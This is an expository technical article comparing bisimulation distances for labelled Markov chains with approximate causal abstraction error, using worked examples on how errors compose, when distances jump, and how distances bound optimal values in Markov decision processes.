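# Approximate bisimulation distances and approximate causal abstraction error: which errors add up and which bound behavior

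## Systems, causal models and the two ways in which errors can add up

Engineers and scientists often replace a detailed model of a system with a simpler one, and then need to know how far they can trust it. Two research fields have developed measures for this. Program verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of software, hardware and protocols, uses bisimulation distances to measure the mismatch between systems that move randomly from state to state. Causal abstraction theory compares causal models, which predict what happens when someone intervenes in a system to change a variable. Its measure, the abstraction error, is roughly the gap between the detailed model's predictions and the simple model's predictions after the same change.

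Both fields began by requiring exact matches, found this too strict, and relaxed it to matching within a numerical error. This error is useful to a modeler only if a small value rules out large differences in behavior, and only if she can predict how errors combine when she simplifies twice or when one part of a system feeds another.

### Merging the states of a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a system that occupies one state at a time and moves to the next with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A labelled Markov chain also gives each state a label, which stands for what an observer can see there. It has a finite set S of states, a function ℓ that assigns each state s its label ℓ(s), and a function P that assigns each state s a probability distribution P(s) over next states. For a set C of states, P(s)(C) is the probability of moving from s into C in one step.

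Suppose a dispatcher sends a job to one of two servers, a and b. Every minute after that the job stays where it is, moves to the other server, finishes or crashes:

| From | to a | to b | to done | to failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A job that reaches "done" or "failed" stays there. States a and b share the label "running", and each of the other three states has its own label. The rows for a and b differ, but an observer who sees only labels cannot tell the servers apart, because from either one the job keeps running with probability 0.5, finishes with probability 0.4 and crashes with probability 0.1.

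Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, gave the general notion. A probabilistic bisimulation is an equivalence relation R on the states such that, whenever R relates s and t,

$$\ell(s) = \ell(t) \quad\text{and}\quad P(s)(C) = P(t)(C) \text{ for every equivalence class } C \text{ of } R.$$

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. In the example the classes are {start}, {a, b}, {done} and {failed}, so the five states shrink to four. Katoen (2011), in the lecture slides *Probabilistic Bisimulation*, turns each class into one state and gives it the transition probabilities of any member, since all members have the same probability of moving into each class. The merged "running" state loops with probability 0.5. In both the original and the reduced chain, a running job eventually finishes with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1)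 = 0.8.

Two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of PCTL, a logic for statements such as "the system reaches a failed state with probability below 0.01". Merging bisimilar states reduces one model of a wireless group communication protocol in Katoen's slides from 3,101,445 states to 135,752. Kemeny and Snell studied the same kind of merging in the 1960s, before the term "bisimulation" existed, and called it "lumpability".

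The second condition has an equivalent form that uses couplings, and the later distances are based on it. A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution on pairs whose marginals are those distributions; it describes how to match up their probability mass. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) recall in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* that R is a bisimulation if related states have equal labels and some coupling of their next-state distributions puts all its mass on related pairs. For servers a and b, such a coupling puts 0.2 on (a, a), 0.3 on (b, a), 0.4 on (done, done) and 0.1 on (failed, failed).

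### Causal models and the square with two routes

A Markov chain describes a system that runs undisturbed, while a structural causal model also describes the effects of interventions. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), such a model has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that computes its value from other variables. A context u assigns a value to every exogenous variable. If the equations contain no loops, the context determines the values of the endogenous variables. An intervention, written X ← x, replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. M(u, i) denotes the state that model M reaches in context u under intervention i.

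Take two heaters with settings X₁ and X₂, which the occupants choose (the context), and two rooms whose temperatures rise by

$$Y_1 = 2X_1 + X_2, \qquad Y_2 = X_1 + 2X_2.$$

A caretaker prefers a coarser model with only the average setting A and the average rise B, and the single law B = 3A. The abstraction map τ takes a state of the detailed (low-level) model to a state of the simple (high-level) model, here by averaging the settings and averaging the rises. (The example is a small case of a linear model that Beckers and Halpern discuss.)

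Now intervene, and set the heaters to 4 and 2. One can run the detailed model first: the rooms warm by 10 and 8 degrees, and τ turns this into A = 3 and B = 9. Or one can translate the intervention first, into A ← 3, and run the simple model, which also gives B = 9. The abstraction is exact if the two routes agree for every context u and every allowed low-level intervention i:

$$\tau\big(M_L(u, i)\big) = M_H\big(\tau_U(u), \omega(i)\big).$$

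M_L and M_H are the low-level and high-level models, τ_U translates contexts, and ω translates interventions. Drawn as arrows, the four maps form a commuting square. Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ so that a modeler cannot hide a mismatch by picking a convenient translation of interventions. They also require τ to be surjective, meaning that every high-level state is the image of some low-level state.

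The modeler does not include setting heater 1 alone among the allowed interventions, because it does not fix the average and so no intervention in the caretaker's model matches it. Beckers and Halpern give a similar example with 99 voters, whom a coarse model replaces with three vote totals, one for each block of 33. Both models can represent a change to the advertisements that the voters see, but only the detailed model can represent a change to one person's vote.

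Merging the states of a Markov chain gives the same kind of square, with the map from each state to its class in the role of τ. The condition on P is that taking a step and then merging gives the same distribution over classes as merging and then taking a step. This must hold for every starting state, whereas the causal square must commute for every context and allowed intervention.

### Why exact matching fails in practice

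Suppose server b is slightly better than in the table, finishing a job with probability 0.401 and crashing with probability 0.099. States a and b are then no longer bisimilar, so a tool that merges only bisimilar states must keep both. Any nonzero change, however small, has the same effect. Yet the system behaves almost as before, since the chance that a job eventually finishes is now about 0.8005 from a and 0.8012 from b. In *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) identify this lack of robustness as the common problem of the exact notions.

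Exact equivalence also doesn't show how much two processes differ. In *Approximate reasoning for real-time probabilistic processes*, Gupta, Jagadeesan and Panangaden consider three processes that start the same subprocess with probability p, p + ε and p + 2ε. The second is closer to the first than the third is, but under exact equivalence all three are simply different. They add that the probabilities in a model usually contain some error, so it is not quite sensible to require exact equality.

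Causal abstraction fails just as easily. If heater 1 warms its own room by 2.2 degrees per unit instead of 2, settings of 4 and 2 produce an average rise of 9.4 degrees, while settings of 2 and 4 produce 9.2. Both pairs have the average setting A = 3, so any law that takes only A as input must be wrong about at least one of them by at least 0.1 degrees. Better fitting cannot remove this error, because the average discards how the settings are divided between the heaters, which now affects the result.

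*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) describes inexact abstraction as the normal situation in science. Its main example is a climate model that compresses maps of wind and sea surface temperature over the equatorial Pacific into two coarse variables. One state of the coarse temperature variable corresponds to El Niño, and the model's predictions are informative but not perfect. A more familiar example is the ideal gas law, which is very useful even though it is inaccurate for real gases.

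### Measuring a mismatch, and how maps stretch it

When the two routes around a square disagree, we need a way to measure by how much. If the outcomes are numbers, their difference is often enough. If they are probability distributions, a standard choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 are at total variation distance 0.1.

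The distance between two next-state distributions depends on which outcomes count as different. In the original table, the distributions of a and b have a total variation distance of 0.3, because b sends the job to server a more often than a does. Over the merged classes the distance is 0, and after the small improvement to server b it is 0.001. The Kantorovich distance refines this idea by giving less weight to differences between outcomes that are close, which is one reason verification researchers adopted it.

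Errors also change size when they pass through a map. The Lipschitz constant of a map is the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance, so the caretaker's law B = 3A has constant 3: an error of 0.1 in the setting becomes 0.3 degrees. A map is non-expansive if its constant is at most 1. Halving a number is non-expansive. So is merging states, as far as total variation is concerned, because every event about classes is already an event about states and merging therefore adds no new event on which two distributions could differ. (Terminology varies: Gupta and colleagues use the word "Lipschitz" for non-expansive maps only.)

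### Adding across levels and adding along layers

The statement that errors "compose" has two meanings, and a measure can be well behaved in one of them and not in the other.

In the first case, a modeler abstracts a model M to M′, and later abstracts M′ to M″. Each model describes the whole system at its own level. Exact abstraction poses little difficulty here, since Beckers and Halpern prove that composing two uniform transformations, a closely related exact notion, gives another uniform transformation. For approximate abstraction, the error from M to M″ would ideally be at most the sum of the errors of the two steps. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, argue that a measure of error should have this property. Modelers work by making small simplifications, and without this property, a modeler who checks each new model only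 against the previous one would learn little about how well it fits the first.

In the heater example, the total error can exceed the sum of the errors from the two steps. With the stronger heater 1 and settings of 4 and 2, the average rise is 9.4 degrees Celsius and the caretaker's law gives 9, an error of 0.4. Let M″ report in Fahrenheit, where every rise is 1.8 times as large, and let it use the rounded law 5.3A. M″ gives 15.9, while converting the caretaker's answer exactly gives 16.2, so the second error is 0.3. The true rise is 16.92 degrees Fahrenheit, so the total error is 1.02, more than 0.4 + 0.3, because the conversion multiplies the first error by 1.8, to 0.72. In general, if the first step has error e, the second has error e′, and the second abstraction map has Lipschitz constant K, the triangle inequality gives a total error of at most Ke + e′. The plain sum e + e′ is therefore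 a valid bound when that map is non-expansive (K ≤ 1).

In the second meaning, there is one system built from stages or layers, each of which passes its output to the next. A modeler replaces every layer with an approximation. The local error of a layer is the gap between the outputs of the real layer and its replacement on the same input. When the layers run in sequence, the second replacement receives the first replacement's output, which differs from the real second layer's input. If the local errors are e₁ and e₂, and the real second layer has Lipschitz constant L, the gap between the final outputs after two layers is at most Le₁ + e₂. For ten layers with local error 0.01 each, the bound is 0.1 if every layer has Lipschitz constant 1, just under 0.02 if the constants are all 0.5, and above 10 if they are all 2.

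The two bounds have the same form. The stretching along layers comes from the system itself, while the stretching across levels comes from the abstraction map and the distances that the modeler chose, and she can often choose others.

### What a small error guarantees

Even an error measure that adds up perfectly may give little information about behavior. A Markov chain run for n steps is a layered system with n identical layers, and each step is non-expansive in total variation, so an error of ε per step grows to at most nε. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this bound is of little help. One chain always shows heads, while another starts at heads but has probability ε of moving to tails at each step. At ε = 0 the starting states are bisimilar. With ε = 0.001, the probability that the second chain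 has reached tails after 100 steps is about 0.095, close to the bound of 0.1. After 1,000 steps the probability is about 0.63, but the bound is 1, which holds for any probability. For any ε > 0, the second chain eventually reaches tails with probability 1, while the first never does.

The same change has little effect on other chains. One chain might toss a fair coin until it lands on tails, while another does the same with a coin whose bias is ε. For this pair, the bisimulation distance that Fatmi and colleagues use, which runs from 0 to 1, stays below 2ε. For the first pair, it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as ε is positive. So a small difference at each step and a small difference in eventual behavior are separate properties, and a measure may track only one of them.

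For causal models, a guarantee holds only for the contexts and interventions that the comparison covers. Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with an extreme case against an earlier, looser definition of exact transformation. They take two unrelated models, allow only the intervention that does nothing, and put all the probability on a single context in each. A map that sends every state of one model to the one state that occurs in the other then satisfies the definition with no error, in either direction. Requiring the match to hold in every context and τ to be surjective rules out such pairs.

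## How probabilistic bisimulation became a distance, 1990 to 2008

The obvious way to repair a relation that breaks at the slightest change in a probability is to allow a tolerance, as Giacalone, Jou and Smolka proposed in *Algebraic Reasoning for Probabilistic Concurrent Systems* (1990). Spork and colleagues credit them with first noticing how fragile the exact relation is. But a relation with a tolerance isn't transitive, so it doesn't sort states into classes that a tool could merge. Suppose two states count as equivalent when their chances of moving to "done" differ by at most 0.01. A state with chance 0.50 is then equivalent to one with 0.51, which is equivalent to one with 0.52, but the first and last are not equivalent. Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues (1999) recount in *Metrics for Labeled Markov Systems* that Jou and Smolka therefore proposed a metric, which gives every pair of processes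 a distance. If neighbouring states in the chain are at most 0.01 apart, the first and last are at most 0.02 apart.

Desharnais and colleagues wanted such a number for practical reasons. One of their examples is a component of a telephone switch, Lucent's 5ESS, that responds to alarms from a complicated second system. The second system is available only as a black box, so it is natural to model it as random. Under that model, the component behaves as required with extremely high probability, but not with certainty, and an engineer wants to know whether it can stand in for an ideal component. They looked for a distance that is zero exactly when two processes are bisimilar and that responds in proportion to a change in one transition. If two processes perform the same action with probabilities r − ε₁ and r − ε₂ and then continue identically, their distance should be at most |ε₁ − ε₂|.

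This last condition concerns a difference that occurs once. Differences that recur are harder, and the smallest example is the earlier pair of chains, one of which shows heads forever while the other has a small chance ε of moving to tails at each step. Call their heads states s and t, and call the tails state u; once there, the chain never leaves. (To compare two separate systems, one places them side by side in a single chain and measures the distance between their starting states.)

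### Formulas that take numerical values

The 1999 definition starts from logic. Two states are bisimilar when they satisfy the same formulas. If formulas took values between 0 and 1 instead of true and false, the largest difference in any formula's value between the two states would measure how far apart they are. Desharnais and colleagues took the idea of a numerical logic from Dexter Kozen, who had generalized logic to probabilistic programs.

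A compact version of the logic appears in van Breugel, Sharma and Worrell (2008), *Approximating a Behavioural Pseudometric without Discount for Probabilistic Systems*. Adapted to chains with labels, it has these rules:

- A label, such as "tails", has value 1 at states that carry it and 0 elsewhere.
- ¬φ has value 1 − φ, and φ ∧ ψ has the smaller of the two values.
- φ ⊖ q, for a rational number q, has value φ − q, or 0 if that is negative.
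- ◇φ has as its value the average of φ over the next state, multiplied by a number c between 0 and 1 called the discount factor:

$$[\![\Diamond\varphi]\!](s) = c\sum_{s'} P(s)(s')\,[\![\varphi]\!](s').$$

The distance between two states is the supremum, over all formulas, of the difference in value:

$$d_c(s,t) = \sup_{\varphi}\big|[\![\varphi]\!](s) - [\![\varphi]\!](t)\big|.$$

We start with c = 1, which means no discounting. The formula "tails" has value 0 at both s and t, while ◇tails has value 0 at s and ε at t. Let φ₀ be "tails" and let φₙ₊₁ be "tails, or ◇φₙ", where "or" takes the larger value and can be defined from ¬ and ∧. The value of φₙ is always 0 at s. At t it is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the probability of seeing tails within n steps. For every positive ε, these values approach 1 as n grows, so their supremum is 1 and the distance is 1. When ε = 0, the distance is 0.

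Defined this way, the distance bounds how much two states can differ on any formula of the logic. But the definition is awkward to calculate with, because it ranges over infinitely many formulas.

### The Kantorovich distance and the fixed point

In 2001 van Breugel and Worrell gave an equivalent definition without formulas. It uses the Kantorovich distance, which turns a distance d between outcomes into a distance between probability distributions:

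$$K_d(\mu,\nu) = \min_{\omega}\sum_{u,v}\omega(u,v)\,d(u,v),$$

where ω ranges over the couplings of μ and ν. As Castiglioni, Gebler and Tini (2016) explain in *Logical Characterization of Bisimulation Metrics*, a coupling is like a schedule for shipping probability mass from μ to ν, and ω(u, v) is the amount that goes from u to v. Each unit costs the distance it travels, and K is the cost of the cheapest schedule. If all different outcomes are at distance 1, the Kantorovich distance is the total variation distance.

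In a Markov chain the outcomes of a step are themselves states, so the distance between two states depends on the distances between their successors. The definition accepts this circularity and describes the distance as a fixed point. Given any candidate d, let

$$\Delta(d)(s,t) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \ell(s)\neq\ell(t),\\ c\,K_d\big(P(s),P(t)\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The bisimulation distance is the least d with Δ(d) = d. (Several papers reverse the order on distances and call it the greatest fixed point, to match the description of bisimilarity as the greatest bisimulation.)

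For the loop, write x for the distance between s and t. Since s has only one successor, only one coupling exists: it puts 1 − ε on the pair (s, t) and ε on the pair (s, u). The labels of s and u differ, so that pair costs 1, and without a discount

$$x = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,x.$$

If ε is positive, the only solution is x = 1. If ε = 0, the equation becomes x = x, which every number from 0 to 1 solves. The value jumps to 0 there because x is defined as the least solution.

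Most pairs are less extreme. In the job dispatcher's chain, the best coupling for server a and the slightly improved server b puts probability 0.001 on a pair with different labels, 0.3 on the two servers again, and the rest on pairs of identical states. The distance x between the servers therefore satisfies x = 0.001 + 0.3x, which gives about 0.0014. The difference recurs here too, but the total stays small because each round has a 70 percent chance of being the last.

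Suppose instead that both loops leak, t to u with probability 0.01 and t′ with probability 0.02. Under the optimal coupling, both leak together with probability 0.01 and t′ leaks alone with probability 0.01, so x = 0.01 + 0.98x and the distance is 0.5. With leaks of 0.0001 and 0.0002 it is still 0.5. For slow leaks of this kind, the undiscounted distance depends only on the ratio of the two rates, because both chains eventually leak and it matters only whether they can be coupled to leak at the same moment.

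Van Breugel and colleagues use a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein to prove that the logical definition and the fixed point give the same distance. The theorem also expresses K as the largest difference between the averages of f under μ and under ν, where f ranges over the non-expansive functions from outcomes to [0, 1]. The values of formulas approximate every function that is non-expansive for the logical distance, so applying Δ to that distance is equivalent to comparing the values of formulas of the form ◇φ. Since these are formulas too, the result is at most the logical distance. Conversely, if a pseudometric d satisfies Δ(d) ≤ d, induction on the structure of formulas shows that no formula separates two states by more than d does, so the logical distance is at most d.

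This argument also implies that any d with Δ(d) ≤ d is an upper bound on the true distance, so we can bound the distance from above without solving for the fixed point.

The operator also extends to systems in which an agent or an environment chooses between several distributions. Each choice at either state is matched with the closest choice at the other, and the largest of the resulting distances is called the Hausdorff distance. Castiglioni and colleagues give an example in which one process has a single option and the other has two, whose Kantorovich distances from that option are 3/4 and 1/2. The distance between the processes is therefore 3/4 times the discount factor.

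### Discounting the future

With a discount factor c below 1, the equation for the loop becomes x = c(ε + (1 − ε)x), and its solution is

$$x = \frac{c\,\varepsilon}{1-c(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For c = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 this is 0.009/0.109, or about 0.083. If the experiment ends with probability 1 − c before each step, x is the probability that t reaches tails before the experiment ends. With c = 0.9 the experiment lasts nine steps on average, so x is a little below 9ε.

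This distance goes to 0 as ε does, so the jump disappears. The same holds for every finite chain. If we start from the zero function and apply Δ repeatedly, each result changes continuously with the transition probabilities. After n rounds the error is at most cⁿ whatever those probabilities are, so the limit is continuous as well. Van Breugel and colleagues note that all discounted distances give rise to the same topology, meaning that the same sequences of states converge under each of them, while the undiscounted distance gives rise to a different one. In the loop example, the leaky states converge to s as ε shrinks under any discount, but stay at distance 1 from s without discounting.

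Desharnais and colleagues therefore argued that the numerical values of a metric matter less than the convergence it describes. This helps little if someone wants an error bound, because the values depend heavily on c. Changing c from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the distance between s and t from 0.083 to about 0.50, and c = 0.999 raises it to about 0.91. Discounting also gives late failures little weight. With c = 0.9, a chain that shows heads for 50 steps and then tails with certainty is at distance 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, from s. That is much closer than t, which leaks one percent per step. Choosing c means assuming how long the system will run, and a modeler who has no such horizon in mind has no good way to pick it.

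The 1999 paper also defines an asymptotic distance, which ignores start-up behavior. It compares what remains of two processes after both have produced the same first j observations, as j grows. The motivating example was a buffer between a producer and a consumer, where analysts usually care about steady operation rather than the initial burst of traffic.

### Computing the distance

The simplest algorithm starts with distance 0 for every pair and applies Δ repeatedly, solving a small transport problem for each pair in each round. With a discount factor of c = 0.9, 44 rounds bring the error below 0.01 for any chain. Van Breugel and colleagues prove that the iteration also converges to the correct distances without a discount, but then no fixed number of rounds is enough for every chain. On the loop, successive rounds produce the values of the formulas φₙ, so coming within 0.01 of the true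 distance takes about 460 rounds for ε = 0.01 and about 46,000 for ε = 0.0001. The early rounds don't reveal how large the remaining error is, because the values are small and change very little.

In 1999, Desharnais and colleagues gave a procedure for c < 1 that evaluates a finite set of formulas up to a fixed depth. The undiscounted case, c = 1, remained open until van Breugel and colleagues found a method for it. They test whether there is a pseudometric d with Δ(d) ≤ d and d(s, t) ≤ m. If there is, the distance is at most m, and otherwise it is greater. Starting from m = 1/2 and halving the interval each time, seven tests fix the distance to within 0.01. On the loop, every test fails because ε + (1 − ε)x ≤ x implies x ≥ 1. Each test amounts to deciding a statement about real numbers of a kind that Alfred Tarski showed to be decidable, and the statement belongs to a fragment that can be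 decided with a polynomial amount of memory. The implementation could handle only small examples.

In 2012 Chen, van Breugel and Worrell showed that the distance can be computed exactly in polynomial time for finite chains with rational probabilities, by using the ellipsoid method to solve a linear program. Bacci, Bacci and colleagues point out in *On-the-Fly Computation of Bisimilarity Distances* (2017) that the ellipsoid method is notoriously slow in practice, and that the faster simplex method doesn't help because the program can have exponentially many constraints. For a related distance on continuous-time chains, they found a linear program with only polynomially many constraints, but it was inefficient even on small examples. Their preferred algorithm picks a coupling for each pair of states it needs, which gives an overestimate of the distance, and then replaces couplings one at a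 time as long as the estimate improves. It visits only the pairs needed to compute the requested distances, and on randomly generated chains it was orders of magnitude faster than competing methods.

Current tools work in a similar way. In 2026 experiments by Fatmi and colleagues, computing all distances took 156 seconds for a 143-state model of a retransmission protocol, 127 seconds for a 77-state model of the anonymity protocol Crowds, and one second for a 147-state leader-election model. Exact merging, by comparison, handles models with millions of states.

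### A fresh tolerance at every step

Desharnais, Laviolette and Tracol returned to the tolerance itself in 2008. For labelled chains, their definition says that a symmetric relation R between states is an ε-bisimulation if related states s and t have the same label and, for every set X of states,

$$P(s)(X) \le P(t)(R(X)) + \varepsilon,$$

where R(X) contains the states related to some member of X. In words, whatever s may do next, t does something related with at least the same probability, give or take ε. For ε = 0 this is ordinary bisimulation. The ε-distance between two states is the smallest tolerance (strictly, the infimum) at which some ε-bisimulation relates them.

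In the loop, the relation that pairs s with t and every state with itself needs a tolerance of only ε, because the chain stays among the heads states with probability 1 from s and 1 − ε from t. No smaller tolerance works, because the probability ε of moving from t to tails has no match from s. The ε-distance is therefore ε, whereas the undiscounted bisimulation distance is 1.

The two numbers differ because the relation allows an error of up to ε at each step. After a step without a leak, the pair is (s, t) again, and the full ε is allowed again. The bisimulation distance instead accumulates leaks across steps, so it is closer to a total over the life of the system, whereas ε is a failure rate.

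Desharnais (2025), in *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting*, defends the rate with the example of a communication channel that fails to send a token with probability ε. An engineer would call this a slightly imperfect implementation of a perfect channel, and the ε-distance between the two is ε. The undiscounted distance is 1, since an imperfect channel in constant use will eventually fail. Both numbers are correct, but each can mislead. The ε-distance alone doesn't show how long the channel can run, and the undiscounted distance is 1 whether the channel fails once a day or once in a million years.

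The ε-distance is also comparatively easy to compute. Any relation that passes the test proves an upper bound on the distance, and such a relation can often be written down by hand. The distance also satisfies the triangle inequality: if s and t match within ε₁, and t and r match within ε₂, then s and r match within ε₁ + ε₂. Tolerances therefore add across successive abstractions, as bisimulation distances do. Matching within a fixed ε still isn't transitive, and Spork and colleagues show that variants that require transitivity, so that states can be grouped into classes and merged, lose this additivity.

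### Replacing Kantorovich with Lévy–Prokhorov

For many years the ε-distance had no description as a fixed point, and it was unclear how it fitted with the theory built around the Kantorovich distance. Desharnais supplied one by keeping the shape of the operator Δ, without a discount, and changing only the distance between distributions. The replacement is the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, the smallest η for which every set X of outcomes satisfies

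$$\mu(X) \le \nu(X_\eta) + \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \nu(X) \le \mu(X_\eta) + \eta,$$

where X_η contains all outcomes less than η away from X. In terms of couplings, one must match all but η of the mass, and the matched outcomes must lie within η of each other. A single number limits both the amount of unmatched mass and the distance across which matching is allowed. (The definition came out of an attempt to make the fixed-point equation work, and only afterwards turned out to be a known distance from probability theory.)

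On the loop the change is easy to see. A mass of ε has no match, and the rest is x apart, so the equation for x is

$$x = \max(\varepsilon, x).$$

The Kantorovich equation adds the new mismatch to what remains of the old one, while the Lévy–Prokhorov equation takes the larger of the new and old mismatches. Every x from ε to 1 solves the Lévy–Prokhorov equation, and the least solution is ε. Desharnais proves that in general the least solution is the ε-distance. The other solutions are informative too, because under each of them the pairs of states closer than η form an η-bisimulation. Kantorovich fixed points lack this property. The other Lévy–Prokhorov solutions include the crudest possible distance, which is 0 for bisimilar states and 1 for all others.

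Under both the Lévy–Prokhorov and Kantorovich distances, relabelling the outcomes with a non-expansive map never moves two distributions further apart. The Kantorovich construction is also a monad in the category-theoretic sense, so one can collapse two random steps into one without increasing distances. Desharnais points out that the Lévy–Prokhorov construction is not a monad, and the loop suggests why. Each step needs a tolerance of ε, but after two steps t has leaked with probability 2ε − ε², so comparing the collapsed steps needs nearly twice the tolerance. The ε-distance leaves out this accumulation, which reappears when several steps are compared at once.

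The table compares the measures on the pairs discussed so far.

| Pair of states | ε-distance | Undiscounted distance | Distance with c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, and t with leak 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.083 |
| t with leak 0.01, and t′ with leak 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.076 |
| Server a, and the improved server b | 0.001 | 0.0014 | 0.0012 |
| s, and a chain that shows tails after exactly 50 steps | 1 | 1 | 0.005 |

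The choice of measure hardly matters for the servers because jobs end quickly, but the measures give different results on systems that run for a long time.

### When the distance jumps

Jaeger and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that the undiscounted distance is sometimes discontinuous, and two recent papers have worked out when this happens. If a modeler estimates t's leak as 0 when it is actually 0.00001, the computed distance between s and t is 0, but the true distance is 1.

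The 2025 paper by Fatmi and colleagues shows that a slight change in the probabilities can make the distance jump up but not down. Small errors in the model can therefore make a computed distance far too low, but not far too high.

In the loop, a positive ε creates a transition that did not exist before, but another example in the same paper shows that the distance can jump without a new transition. Two people toss coins forever, one with a fair coin and the other with a coin that lands on tails with probability 1/2 + ε. Every transition already exists at ε = 0, yet the distance is 0 there and 1 for every ε above it. Under any coupling, the tosses disagree with probability at least ε each time, so the equation is again x = ε + (1 − ε)x. The difference is also observable in the long run. If tails adds a point and heads subtracts one, the fair coin's score swings back and forth forever, while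 the biased coin's score drifts to infinity.

Fatmi and colleagues (2026) give an exact criterion for when the undiscounted distance δ is continuous at a pair of states. Choosing a coupling for every pair of states lets the two chains run jointly as one chain of pairs, and δ is the lowest probability, over all choices, that the joint run ever reaches a pair with different labels. The probability that it reaches a pair of identical states, from which the two runs can stay together for good, is at most 1 − δ. The distance is continuous at the starting pair exactly when some choice of couplings attains this bound. If none does, some probability remains that the two runs continue forever through pairs of distinct states with the same label, so a small error has unlimited steps in which to separate them.

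The pair (s, t) at ε = 0 is a clear example of this. Its distance is 0, so continuity would require the runs to meet with probability 1, but s and t each stay where they are and never meet. The servers a and b in the original table satisfy this requirement. In each round, the coupled jobs land in the same state with probability 0.7 and otherwise occupy the two servers again, so they eventually meet with probability 1. The distance can also be discontinuous for non-bisimilar pairs. In one of the paper's examples, two pairs both have distance 0.05, and under a perturbation one distance grows gradually while the other jumps to 1.

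An algorithm can check the criterion in polynomial time, and on all but one of the benchmarks with discontinuities, the check took less time than computing the distances. Fragile pairs were common in some models and absent from others. In the retransmission protocol, the distance was continuous for only 8 to 35 percent of state pairs, depending on the property and the size of the model, and in Crowds for 17 percent. Most of those continuous pairs were already at distance 1, so their distance could not jump upward. The distance was continuous for 95 percent of pairs in a model of coupled oscillators, and for every pair in several other benchmarks, including the leader-election protocol.

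The criterion allows for any small change to the probabilities, including one that adds new transitions. Modelers often know which transitions are possible and are unsure only about their probabilities. Fatmi and colleagues leave the characterization for that case open. They also don't yet have a general bound on how high the distance can jump.

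## What closeness guarantees about behavior, and when close states can be merged

The undiscounted bisimulation distance between two states limits how much the value of any formula can differ between them, including the probability of eventually reaching a given label. Fatmi and colleagues describe how a verification tool can use this bound. If two states are at distance 0.05 and an error of 0.1 is acceptable, the tool can compute a formula's value for one state and reuse it for the other.

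The ε-distance and the discounted distances give no such guarantee about the long run, but they still bound differences in behavior if only a limited number of steps matter. In decision problems, the discount limits that number.

### Optimal values in decision problems

A Markov decision process is a Markov chain with choices. In each state s an agent picks an action a, receives a reward $r_s^a$ between 0 and 1, and moves on according to a distribution $P_s^a$. A reward that arrives t steps later counts only $\gamma^t$ times as much, for some discount factor γ below 1. The optimal value V\*(s) is the largest expected total that the agent can achieve from s, and it satisfies the Bellman equation

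$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big( r_s^a + \gamma \sum_{u} P_s^a(u)\, V^*(u) \Big).$$

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2004, carried the bisimulation distance over to this setting. Their distance is the least fixed point of

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big( c_R\,|r_s^a - r_t^a| + c_T\, K_d(P_s^a, P_t^a) \Big),$$

where K is the Kantorovich distance and the positive weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ add up to at most 1. They proved that if $\gamma \le c_T$, then

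$$|V^*(s) - V^*(t)| \le \frac{d(s,t)}{c_R}.$$

The proof follows the standard way of computing V\*, which starts from V₀ = 0 and applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation again and again. Let Vₙ be the result after n rounds, and let dₙ be the result of applying the distance equation n times, starting from the zero distance. The claim is that $c_R|V_n(s) - V_n(t)| \le d_n(s,t)$ for every n. For n = 0 both sides are 0. If the claim holds for n, we use the fact that two maxima over the same actions differ by at most the largest difference for any one action:

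$$c_R|V_{n+1}(s) - V_{n+1}(t)| \le \max_a \Big( c_R|r_s^a - r_t^a| + c_T \Big|\sum_u \big(P_s^a(u) - P_t^a(u)\big) f(u)\Big| \Big), \qquad f = \frac{\gamma\, c_R}{c_T} V_n.$$

Because γ/c_T is at most 1, f is non-expansive with respect to dₙ by the claim for n. The values of f also lie between 0 and 1, since Vₙ is at most 1/(1 − γ) and c_R is at most 1 − c_T. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, the averages of f under two distributions differ by at most the Kantorovich distance between the distributions. The right-hand side is therefore at most dₙ₊₁(s, t), and taking the limit as n grows gives the result.

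The condition γ ≤ c_T means that the distance must not discount the future more steeply than the agent does. Suppose there is only one action, and two states give no reward for ten steps, after which one gives reward 1 at every step and the other still gives 0. With γ = 0.9, their values are about 3.49 and 0. The weights c_T = 0.9 and c_R = 0.1 give a distance of about 0.349, and dividing it by c_R gives a bound of about 3.49, which equals the true gap. With c_T = c_R = 0.5, which violates the condition, the distance is about 0.001, and dividing it by c_R gives about 0.002, far below the true gap.

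Ferns and colleagues suggest c_T = γ and c_R = 1 − γ as natural weights. Later work often drops the weight on rewards. For example, *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a version with c_R = 1 and c_T = γ. The distance is then in the same units as the values, and the optimal values V\* of two states differ by at most the distance between them. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) proved that the optimal value also varies continuously with the distance when there are infinitely many states.

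### Values in a merged model

Ferns and colleagues wanted these distances mainly for merging states. They pick some seed states, put every other state into a cluster whose seed is at most ε away, and average the rewards and transition probabilities over each cluster. Two members of a cluster are then at most 2ε apart, and the optimal value of a state differs from that of its cluster by at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{c_R\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

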